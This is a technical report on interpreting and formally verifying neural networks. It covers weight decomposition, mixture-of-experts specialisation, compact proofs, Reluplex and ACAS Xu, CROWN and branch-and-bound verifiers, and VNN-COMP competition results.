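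The stochastic method recovered components of the right length and also succeeded on a three-layer version with 102 functions and 51 neurons, on which the earlier method had worked poorly. But the two methods gave different results for the 50-neuron network. In the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output, the earlier method found about 100 components, roughly one per function, while the stochastic method found one large component that every function uses. The stochastic method's developers attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. They are probably right, since the stochastic method's components match the original computation more closely. But they had been unsure of the answer beforehand, even though they had built the network themselves. An engineer relying on the earlier result would have traced each function to its own output weights, which do not exist if the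 stochastic method's result is correct.

Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all its weight matrices, except the two that convert between tokens and numbers, into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and on average 205 were important for each token. Many pieces have recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "or". The program that automatically labelled the pieces made mistakes. For example, it missed that two of them mostly respond to the position directly after the first token of a text.

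To show that the pieces are useful, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one that is active at the start of emoticons, and the model became much more likely to complete them as surprised faces. They admit that they picked an easy case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, but an engineer can't tell from it which computation changed.

The decomposition accounts for only part of the model's behaviour. When the researchers kept just the pieces with an importance above zero, the prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. They also used a program to search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 search steps, the divergence from the original output (zero if the two are identical) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, which means the output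 was completely different.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an explanation shouldn't have to survive every such search, because a search can exploit faint noise in inactive parts through combinations that almost never occur. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand the model, and nobody removes pieces in operation. Failing the search is more serious for a trace, because an engineer would take "unimportant on this input" as permission to leave the piece out. The size of the trace also depends on how strict the test is. For the text "< u , v", the researchers found 14 pieces that together predict the closing bracket, but the prediction failed completely once the search could partly switch the other pieces back on. For the shorter text "< u", an explanation built to withstand such a search contained 162 pieces.

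Later work by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), *Weights Read and Write Features*, studied larger models but decomposed only one weight matrix in each of three. The largest model, Qwen-3-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. They point out that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses, so their method ties each piece to a pattern in the numbers that pass through the model. To test the pieces, they gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62 percent of the time for pieces of Gemma-2-2B found with their method, and 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing, for pieces found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. However, Cao and colleagues left out the training step that checks whether unimportant pieces can be removed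 in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces are easier to describe, but without that step there is less reason to think that the unimportant ones can be ignored.

### Experts as ready-made parts

In a mixture of experts, the designer has already divided the parameters into parts, and the router's choices show which parts ran on each token. If each expert also had a recognisable function, engineers could trace requirements to experts without decomposing the network themselves.

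In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons inside experts with neurons in ordinary models by testing how well a few neurons are enough to detect a concept. The experts' neurons were more specialised, and the difference grew as routers selected a smaller share of the experts. They also used an automatic method to describe hundreds of whole experts. They concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting formulas), rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in particular tokens.

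Other researchers doubt that experts are so self-contained. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reviews growing evidence that experts specialise by function or meaning. It also reviews a claim that selective activation spreads knowledge over more parts, and findings that many experts across layers work together to produce a behaviour. These findings are compatible, because an expert can have a narrow function and still be only one of many that a behaviour needs.

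Some behaviour, including some that matters for safety, does depend on a few individual experts. A trace for such behaviour would have to include the router, because an expert contributes only on the tokens that reach it, and show that a description such as "closes brackets" covers everything the expert does. Requirements are usually about the whole output, such as "never recommend a dose above the limit", and no expert has that specific function. Expert descriptions could help engineers choose tests, for example by revealing an expert that no test has used, but they don't show that the requirement holds.

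### Inputs nobody sampled

All these explanations come from running networks on a sample of inputs, and they can be correct on the whole sample and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the two-neuron example had a third neuron:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + 10 ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.95)

The third neuron is on only in a triangle at the corner (0, 1), which covers one eight-hundredth of the square. The explanation "the network computes the distance between its inputs" is exactly right everywhere else. At (0, 1) the output is 1.5, which violates the requirement y ≤ 1. A thousand random inputs would all miss the triangle about 29 percent of the time, and nothing in such a sample would train a decomposition to mark the third neuron's weights as important on any input.

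The same can happen in the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a piece as unused if its average importance was at most one in a million. A piece that was essential on one token in two million would fall below that threshold. Their search for damaging removals doesn't solve this, because it varies which pieces the program removes but still takes its texts from a sample. The importance values are also predictions by another trained network, which may be wrong on unusual text.

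One can rely on an explanation for every allowed input only after stating it as a claim about all of those inputs and proving it. For the three-neuron network, such a claim would be "neuron 3 is off everywhere in the square". This is false because neuron 3's sum reaches its maximum of 0.05 at (0, 1), so trying to prove the claim would reveal the fault.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. It has one layer and, going by the sizes of its matrices, about 8,300 parameters. It has no ReLU neurons, but its attention, the weights it uses to mix information from the four positions, changes with the input. The researchers trained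 151 such networks from different random starting points, and the networks were right on 99.92 percent of inputs on average.

In their explanation, the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For example, if the two largest numbers are 62 and 63, 63 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 62, so the network should output 63.

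Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into calculations that guarantee a minimum accuracy. The simplest calculation doesn't use the explanation and runs the network on all 64^4, or 16.8 million, inputs. Another relies on attention mixing its inputs in proportions that add up to 1. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of those sequences, so the program can skip the mixtures. The shortest calculations also use the rest of the explanation. For instance, they treat many small numbers as one group and assume the worst member each time.

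| Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second calculation is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This reduction is unnecessary for this network, because running every input is practical and gives the exact answer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 inputs, and only the shorter calculations would still be practical.

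All 151 networks were almost always right, so the 70.2 percent bound reflects imprecision in the proof rather than poor performance by the networks. Part of that imprecision depends on the mathematics rather than on the explanation, since the bound drops to 34.9 percent without one technique for adding up bounds. The explanation also matters. Among proofs of about the same length, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the "larger number, more attention" rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations made by other methods, and cites further work on such proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

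Gross and colleagues prove that each calculation gives a valid minimum for any weights put into it. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, the minimum is still valid, though it comes out too low to be useful. An authority can therefore rely on the minimum without believing the explanation, a great advantage that none of the decompositions or expert descriptions has.

The result still doesn't prove a safety requirement in the sense used here, because accuracy is an average. A network with 99.92 percent accuracy is wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it violates the requirement "the output is always the largest number". Proving that a requirement holds for every input needs a bound of 100 percent, so the proof can't use any approximation that lowers the bound. Alternatively, if the system can reject inputs, engineers could allow only those for which the calculation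 has shown the output to be correct.

The main obstacle to larger networks is that small unexplained errors add up. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, a rank-one matrix describes almost all of how attention depends on the numbers. The remainder is tiny, but computing it exactly means multiplying several large matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. When the researchers instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The overestimate grows quickly with depth. If each of three factors may be 10 percent too large, their product may be 33 percent too large. With sixty factors, it may be about 300 times too large.

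In a real network most of these errors cancel out, but a proof can rely on this only if someone can explain why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest that future work could estimate the typical error rather than assume the worst one. An authority would then receive an estimate instead of a proof.

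## Proof by splitting cases and by bounding outputs

Formal verification programs use a network's parameters to work out which outputs it can produce on the allowed inputs, so they don't need an explanation of how the network works. A program can check each activation pattern that these inputs can produce separately, or calculate limits on the outputs that hold for all the patterns at once. The strongest current verifiers combine both methods.

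### One linear problem per activation pattern

Within one linear region, a ReLU network computes a single formula. Finding the highest value of a linear formula under linear inequalities, such as those that describe the region, is called linear programming, and computers do it quickly. An exact verifier can therefore fix every neuron as on or off, solve the linear problem and move on to the next combination. The two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) with inputs from 0 to 1, has four combinations:

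| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Formula for y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 − x2 | 1, at (1, 0) |
| off | on | x2 − x1 | 1, at (0, 1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | – | no such input |

None of the highest values exceeds 1, so the requirement y ≤ 1 holds for every input in the square. This method also catches the fault that full path coverage missed, an output weight of 3 for neuron 2. With that weight, the second row would give y = 3 at (0, 1), which is a counterexample.

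Splitting cases is difficult because the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons doubles with every ReLU neuron. A network with 300 of them has about 2 × 10^90 combinations. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that general-purpose logic solvers treat each ReLU as an either-or statement and may end up trying every combination.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of the splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that starts from trial values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. For each ReLU neuron, the program stores the sum it receives and its output as separate numbers, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would give for that sum.

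They demonstrate this on a network with the same two neurons as the example but a single input z in place of x1 − x2, so that y = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The question is whether any z between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The program proceeds as follows:

1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the two neurons' outputs added together, so the program raises neuron 1's output to 0.5.
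3. Neuron 1 now has an output of 0.5 and a sum of 0, which contradicts ReLU, so the program raises the sum to 0.5.
4. That sum must equal z, so z becomes 0.5, and neuron 2's sum becomes −0.5. ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, which is already neuron 2's output, and all the numbers agree.

The program finds the answer, z = 0.5, without assuming which neuron is on. If repeated repairs to the same neuron fail, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and solves each. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs because this worked well in practice.

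The program also narrows the possible range of each neuron's sum as it searches. If a sum can no longer be negative, the neuron must be on in that branch and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splitting about 10 percent of the neurons, the program did not need to split the rest. When a branch leads to a contradiction, the program identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

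A verifier is sound if every requirement it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the requirement or finds a violation. Katz and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete, but their proof doesn't cover the rounded arithmetic their program uses.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The main test was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory for it. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues note that such tests can't rule out faults between the points tested.

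There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, six of which show the range of results:

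| Requirement, in short | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
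| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The other four requirements concerned one network each, and the program proved them all in 5 to 50 hours. In total, it proved 130 of the 171 pairs of network and requirement, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5. For the first requirement in the table, it needed about 37,000 splits per proved network, a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10^90 combinations.

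Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. This may be a good reason to drop the requirement, but a developer who drops a requirement after the network has failed it should have to justify the decision independently. The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already suggested this, and the plan was to retrain the network.

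Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems. In each, the solver had to find an input that raises an output to a given value. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. With four hours per problem, two of the four logic solvers failed on all eight and the other two solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three within a second, but timed out whenever it had to split cases.

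### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could find one quickly whenever one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has an input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes this for the condition above:

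1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The output is the sum of the results, so with 20 conditions it reaches 20 only if the inputs satisfy all of them. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below 20 would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

Since the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, the network needs extra neurons to rule out values such as 0.5. Requiring ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) to equal 0.5 does this, since only 0 and 1 are that far from 0.5. Katz and colleagues proposed computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and requiring a result between 0 and ε, but this fails to rule out x = 0.5, which gives 0. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and confirmed its conclusion.

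They also showed that the problem stays as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero), so a developer can't avoid the difficulty just by choosing a simple architecture. But NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of a given size, and a trained network may not be one of them. Difficulty varied in the ACAS Xu results, where the same program proved some requirements in minutes per network and failed to settle others.

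### Yes-or-no variables

A ReLU network can also go to an optimiser such as Gurobi as a mixed-integer problem, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's sum z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and call its output h. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives these constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u a, h ≤ z − l (1 − a), a is 0 or 1

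If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. The variable a indicates whether the neuron is on, and the optimiser searches over its values.

Many neurons don't need this variable. If l is zero or more, the neuron is on for every allowed input, and if u is zero or less, it is always off. These neurons are called stable. Only the remaining neurons, called unstable, can switch within the set of allowed inputs.

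Narrow ranges also help the optimiser because they rule out more combinations early. In their comparison with Gurobi, Katz and colleagues used one very large constant instead of each neuron's own l and u, so the comparison probably understates what a mixed-integer solver can do.

If a can also be a fraction, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but h can then be higher than its true value. The constraints allow h to be at most u (z − l) / (u − l), the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. Faster verifiers are based on this line.

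### Limits that hold for every pattern

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on the network's values over the allowed inputs. The simplest version uses intervals. To find the lower limit of a neuron's weighted sum, the program uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the upper limit, then applies ReLU to both.

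In the two-neuron example, x1 − x2 lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, and so does x2 − x1. After ReLU, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1. The intervals don't capture the fact that the two sums are negatives of each other, which prevents both neurons from reaching 1 at once.

These losses build up in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two graphics processors, which forced them to use intervals for some of the inner neurons. This made the lower bound on the output worse than using a more precise method throughout, by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and up to 792 for a six-layer one.

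The more precise method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It limits each neuron by linear formulas instead of fixed numbers. For an unstable neuron with a sum z between l and u, the formulas are

α z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l)

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. A stable neuron needs no approximation, because its output is exactly z or exactly 0. The program works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until only the network's inputs are left. It can then read off the highest value by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger.

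In the example, write z for x1 − x2. Both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so their upper lines are

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5 (z + 1)

ReLU(−z) ≤ 0.5 (−z + 1)

The right-hand sides add up to 1 because z cancels. This proves y ≤ 1 for every input in the square without checking each activation pattern separately.

For a network with m layers of n neurons, the work grows in proportion to m²n³, far more slowly than if it doubled with every added neuron. Zhang and colleagues' program took about a minute on one processor core for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. It also handles smooth neuron functions such as the sigmoid by enclosing them between straight lines in the same way, which takes about 20 percent more computing time. Bound propagation can therefore cover networks whose neurons are never exactly off and that have no activation patterns to check.

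The tradeoff is that CROWN is incomplete. Its bounds are always valid, but they may be too loose to prove a true requirement, and more computing time doesn't tighten them.

### Bounding first, then splitting

A second small network shows how to tighten the limits:

y = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.5), with z = x1 − x2

The output is 0 for negative z, rises to 0.5 at z = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at z = 1. The requirement y ≤ 0.6 is therefore true, but the methods so far can't prove it:

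| Method | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 |
| CROWN with the slope rule of Zhang and colleagues | 1 |
| CROWN with the best slope | 0.75 |
| CROWN after splitting on neuron 1 | 0.5 |

Neuron 2 has a negative output weight, so an upper limit on y uses its lower line, α(z − 0.5). Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. The sum of neuron 2 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so α is 0 and the limit is 0.5(z + 1), which reaches 1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the limit. With α = 0.25, the limit becomes 0.75 for every z. No other slope does better, because the limit is 1 − α at z = 1 and 3α at z = −1. No slope can bring both below 0.6, because the first requires α above 0.4 and the second requires α below 0.2.

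We can now split the problem into two cases, with neuron 1 on or off. If it is on, its output is exactly z, and with α = 0.5 the limit is z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5. If it is off, z is at most 0, so z − 0.5 is negative, neuron 2 is also off, and y is 0. Since y is below 0.6 in both cases, this one split proves the requirement.

This procedure is called branch and bound. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its general form in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*. The program calculates a limit. If the limit doesn't prove the requirement, the program runs the real network on the input where the requirement appears to fail. In the example, CROWN with α = 0 gives the input (1, 0), which is a false alarm because the limit there is 1 but the real output is 0. After a false alarm, the program splits an unstable neuron and repeats the procedure on each of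 the two cases. Once it has split every unstable neuron in a branch, only an exact linear problem remains, so the search always ends given enough time.

### How alpha-beta-CROWN uses the splits

Alpha-beta-CROWN, a widely used verifier that won the 2025 international competition, works on this principle. Its developers first had to solve a problem with CROWN, which calculates its limits over the whole set of allowed inputs and ignores the conditions that splits add, such as "z is at least 0".

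Suppose the requirement for the second network is y ≥ 0. In the branch where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, y equals z, which is never negative there because neuron 1 is on only if z is positive. But CROWN bounds z over the whole square, where z goes down to −1, so it would fail to prove the requirement even with every neuron fixed. Earlier verifiers called a linear programming solver for such cases, which is slow.

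Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the condition into the formula instead. Because z is at least 0 in this branch, subtracting a positive multiple of it can only lower the result:

y ≥ z − β z, for any β of 0 or more

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere in the square, which proves y ≥ 0 for this branch. The program finds good values for all the α and β by adjusting them in small steps. Every permitted value gives a valid limit, so the program can stop at any time without risking a false proof. It can also use the β to detect branches that contain no inputs. In the second network, neuron 1 can't be off while neuron 2 is on, since z would have to be both negative and above 0.5. In such a branch, raising the β can improve the limit indefinitely, so the program discards the branch.

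These computations are all matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their program with an older one that used linear programming and chose neurons to split by the same rule. On 100 robustness requirements for an image network, the older program took 2,368 seconds on average and reached the one-hour time limit on 36 percent. The new one took 226 seconds on average and reached the limit on 6 percent, although it examined about 500 times as many branches. Part of the gain comes from the faster hardware, which the new method makes usable.

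The benefit of adding splitting to bounding varies widely. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved robustness for 1 percent of 200 test images, while branch and bound proved it for 70.5 percent. Another 23.5 percent were either misclassified to begin with or had counterexamples found by an attack program, which left 6 percent undecided. For an object-recognition network, CROWN alone proved robustness for 24.1 percent of images and branch and bound for 24.8 percent, the most that could be proved.

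Later additions to alpha-beta-CROWN reduce the number of branches. According to the developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool now also derives inequalities that exclude impossible combinations and uses a mixed-integer solver for some small networks.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse results from one proof in related proofs. A combination of neuron states that is impossible on a set of inputs is also impossible on any subset, so their program stores these combinations and reuses them when an engineer checks a smaller set. This made it up to 1.9 times faster. Fukuda and colleagues order the search so that their program tries the branches most likely to contain a counterexample first. It was up to 24.7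 times faster than existing verifiers, but the order matters much less when the requirement holds, because the program then has to check every branch anyway.

### Why small regions are easier

A verifier only has to split unstable neurons, and their number depends on the set of allowed inputs. If the inputs in the two-neuron example stay within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.3) in each coordinate, x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so neuron 1 is always on and neuron 2 is always off. The network is then a single linear formula on this region, and y is at most 0.7. If the inputs can move by 0.3 instead, x1 − x2 can be positive or negative, so both neurons become unstable.

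With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k combinations, however many stable neurons the network has. A network with 10,000 neurons, of which 20 are unstable, has at most about a million combinations, while one with 300 neurons, all unstable, has up to 2 × 10^90. In a deep network, the verifier must identify the stable neurons from the bounds it computes. If these bounds are loose, it will treat some neurons as unstable although they never switch, so a better bounding method also reduces the amount of splitting.

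Katz and colleagues tested whether one ACAS Xu network's advisory stayed the same within various distances of five inputs, with distance measured on the network's own input scale. For one input, proof time rose with distance, from 6 seconds at 0.01 to 4 minutes at 0.025, 22 minutes at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1.

Proof time depends on more than region size. For another input, the advisory stayed the same within 0.025 but not within 0.05. The proof for 0.025 took 609 seconds, compared with 53 to 221 seconds for three inputs whose advisories stayed the same up to 0.1. Loose limits are less likely to prove a requirement that holds only narrowly, so the verifier probably has to split more often.

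Dividing a large region into small ones does not always save time either. For a network with five inputs, halving the distance means that covering the original region takes 2^5 = 32 small ones. If each took 22 minutes, like the one with distance 0.05, the total would be nearly 12 hours, three times as long as the single proof for 0.1. For images, where every pixel is an input, this division is impractical, which is one reason researchers usually prove robustness only around selected images.

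### "Proved", "violated" and "unknown"

"Violated" is the easiest answer to trust because it comes with a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. When verifiers disagreed in the competition, Kaulen and colleagues accepted "violated" only if the counterexample was valid. The engineers still have to decide whether the network or the requirement is at fault, as with the 35 ACAS Xu networks.

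"Proved" means that no allowed input violates the requirement, including inputs that activate neurons no test has ever switched on. The three-neuron network from the discussion of explanations shows the benefit:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + 10 ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.95)

The network's third neuron is on only in a small corner of the square, which random tests can miss but a verifier can't. The neuron's sum ranges from −1.95 to 0.05, so it is unstable and CROWN includes its upper line in the calculation. CROWN's upper bound on y is 1.5, at the input (0, 1), and running the network there also gives 1.5, so a single pass has found a real violation of y ≤ 1.

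A proof covers only the inputs specified in the formula, which may be fewer than the formula's description in words suggests. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is straight ahead and approaching" means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, nearly opposite courses, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The proof does not cover an intruder 1,400 feet away, nor does it show that following the advisories over a whole encounter avoids a collision, because it covers only single advisories. An authority should therefore compare the numbers in the formula with the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

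A verifier returns "unknown" when its limits are too loose or it runs out of time, so this result doesn't show whether the requirement holds. Reluplex timed out on the ACAS Xu requirement "never a strong turn", which covered every direction and every distance up to 60,760 feet. The timeout may have been due to the size of that region rather than a fault in the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a branch-and-bound search stopped early still provides a valid limit. If a verifier can't prove y ≤ 0.6 but has proved y ≤ 0.75, the engineers can check whether the rest of the system tolerates 0.75.

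## How far proofs reach and whether they hold for the deployed system

Published results for different verifiers are hard to compare because developers can choose examples on which their own verifier does well. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, the organisers run every verifier on the same networks and requirements, using rented machines of equal cost. Tool developers, university groups and companies such as Collins Aerospace propose the problems. The results show which networks verifiers can handle and how often a verifier claims to have proved a requirement that the network violates.

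### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A correct "proved" or "violated" scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. A tool that guesses gains points on average if fewer than one in 16 of its guesses are wrong. The penalty discourages wild guessing, but an aviation authority would expect far greater reliability.

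Related problems form a benchmark, and the best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues compared seven verifiers on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon in July, had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The top seven were:

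| Place | 2025 (score out of 1,600) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN (1,566.9) | alpha-beta-CROWN |
| 2 | NeuralSAT (1,430.2) | Vibecheck |
| 3 | PyRAT (1,228.4) | PyRAT |
| 4 | CORA (987.2) | NeuralSAT |
| 5 | NNV (796.4) | NNV |
| 6 | nnenum (740.3) | CORA |
| 7 | SobolBox (593.3) | Bright |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It finished ahead of tools that other groups had spent years developing.

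In the regular track of 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95 percent. This figure depends heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplied 1,080 of the problems and whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. The results for individual benchmarks, some of them from the extended track, are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
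|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13 thousand | 5 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4 thousand | 30 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% |

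Verification of ACAS Xu has clearly improved since Reluplex. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, within a limit of about two minutes per combination.

The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 18 problems for the largest network, VGGNet16, but failed on more than a third of those for the tiny vision transformers. This is partly because some of the VGGNet16 requirements allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a simple bounding method could handle. The 62.5 percent success rate for the transformers therefore applies to hard cases, not ordinary images.

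The Relusplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. Its program rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but exactly the same outputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 77.7 percent of the 2025 problems, while the runner-up, PyRAT, settled only 35 percent. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and satisfy the same requirements, even though a proof is practical for only one of them.

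Developers can use this in their favour by training networks that are easier to verify, but verification remains expensive. Ladner and colleagues describe six image networks trained for provable robustness, on which alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It timed out on 2,994. For two networks that classify small colour photographs, the results were:

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
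|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network has a lower proved share than the standard one but may still be more robust. If every requirement that timed out were true, the wider network's share would be 74.61 percent, against 72.62 percent for the standard network. An authority that compared only the proved shares would be measuring how often the verifier succeeds as well as how robust the networks are.

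### What fills the memory

Alpha-beta-CROWN normally runs on a single graphics processor, so the whole computation must fit in that processor's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to get around this limit by using two processors. Besides the method that forced them to use loose intervals, they tested one that stores half of each weight matrix on each processor and reassembles each matrix just before it is used. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single processor. When they ran CROWN without branch and bound, peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent for networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer.

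With branch and bound, using two processors no longer reduced the memory needed on each. For a digit-recognition network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, processing 4,096 branches at once needed 1,537 megabytes on one processor and 1,541 on each of two. Nearly all of this memory held the adjustable slopes α of the unstable neurons. The program keeps separate slopes for each branch and each output condition, so the number of slopes grows quickly. For an object-recognition network with 95 megabytes of weights, the slopes needed more than 4 gigabytes.

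Storing the weights across more processors would therefore help the strongest verifiers very little. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes instead, but they have not tried it. A verifier can also work on fewer branches at a time, but then it takes longer.

Current language models are far beyond this range. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, and even the part it activates per token is about 750 times as large. Architecture also makes verification harder. The vision transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and replaces layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. None of the networks in the 2025 competition generated text.

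The competition also leaves out routing. One benchmark comes from a database index in which one network selects which of several others will run. Because verifiers did not support this switch well, the proposers trained a single, larger network to replace them. This was sensible for a competition, but a developer whose product contains a router can't assume that the results apply to that product.

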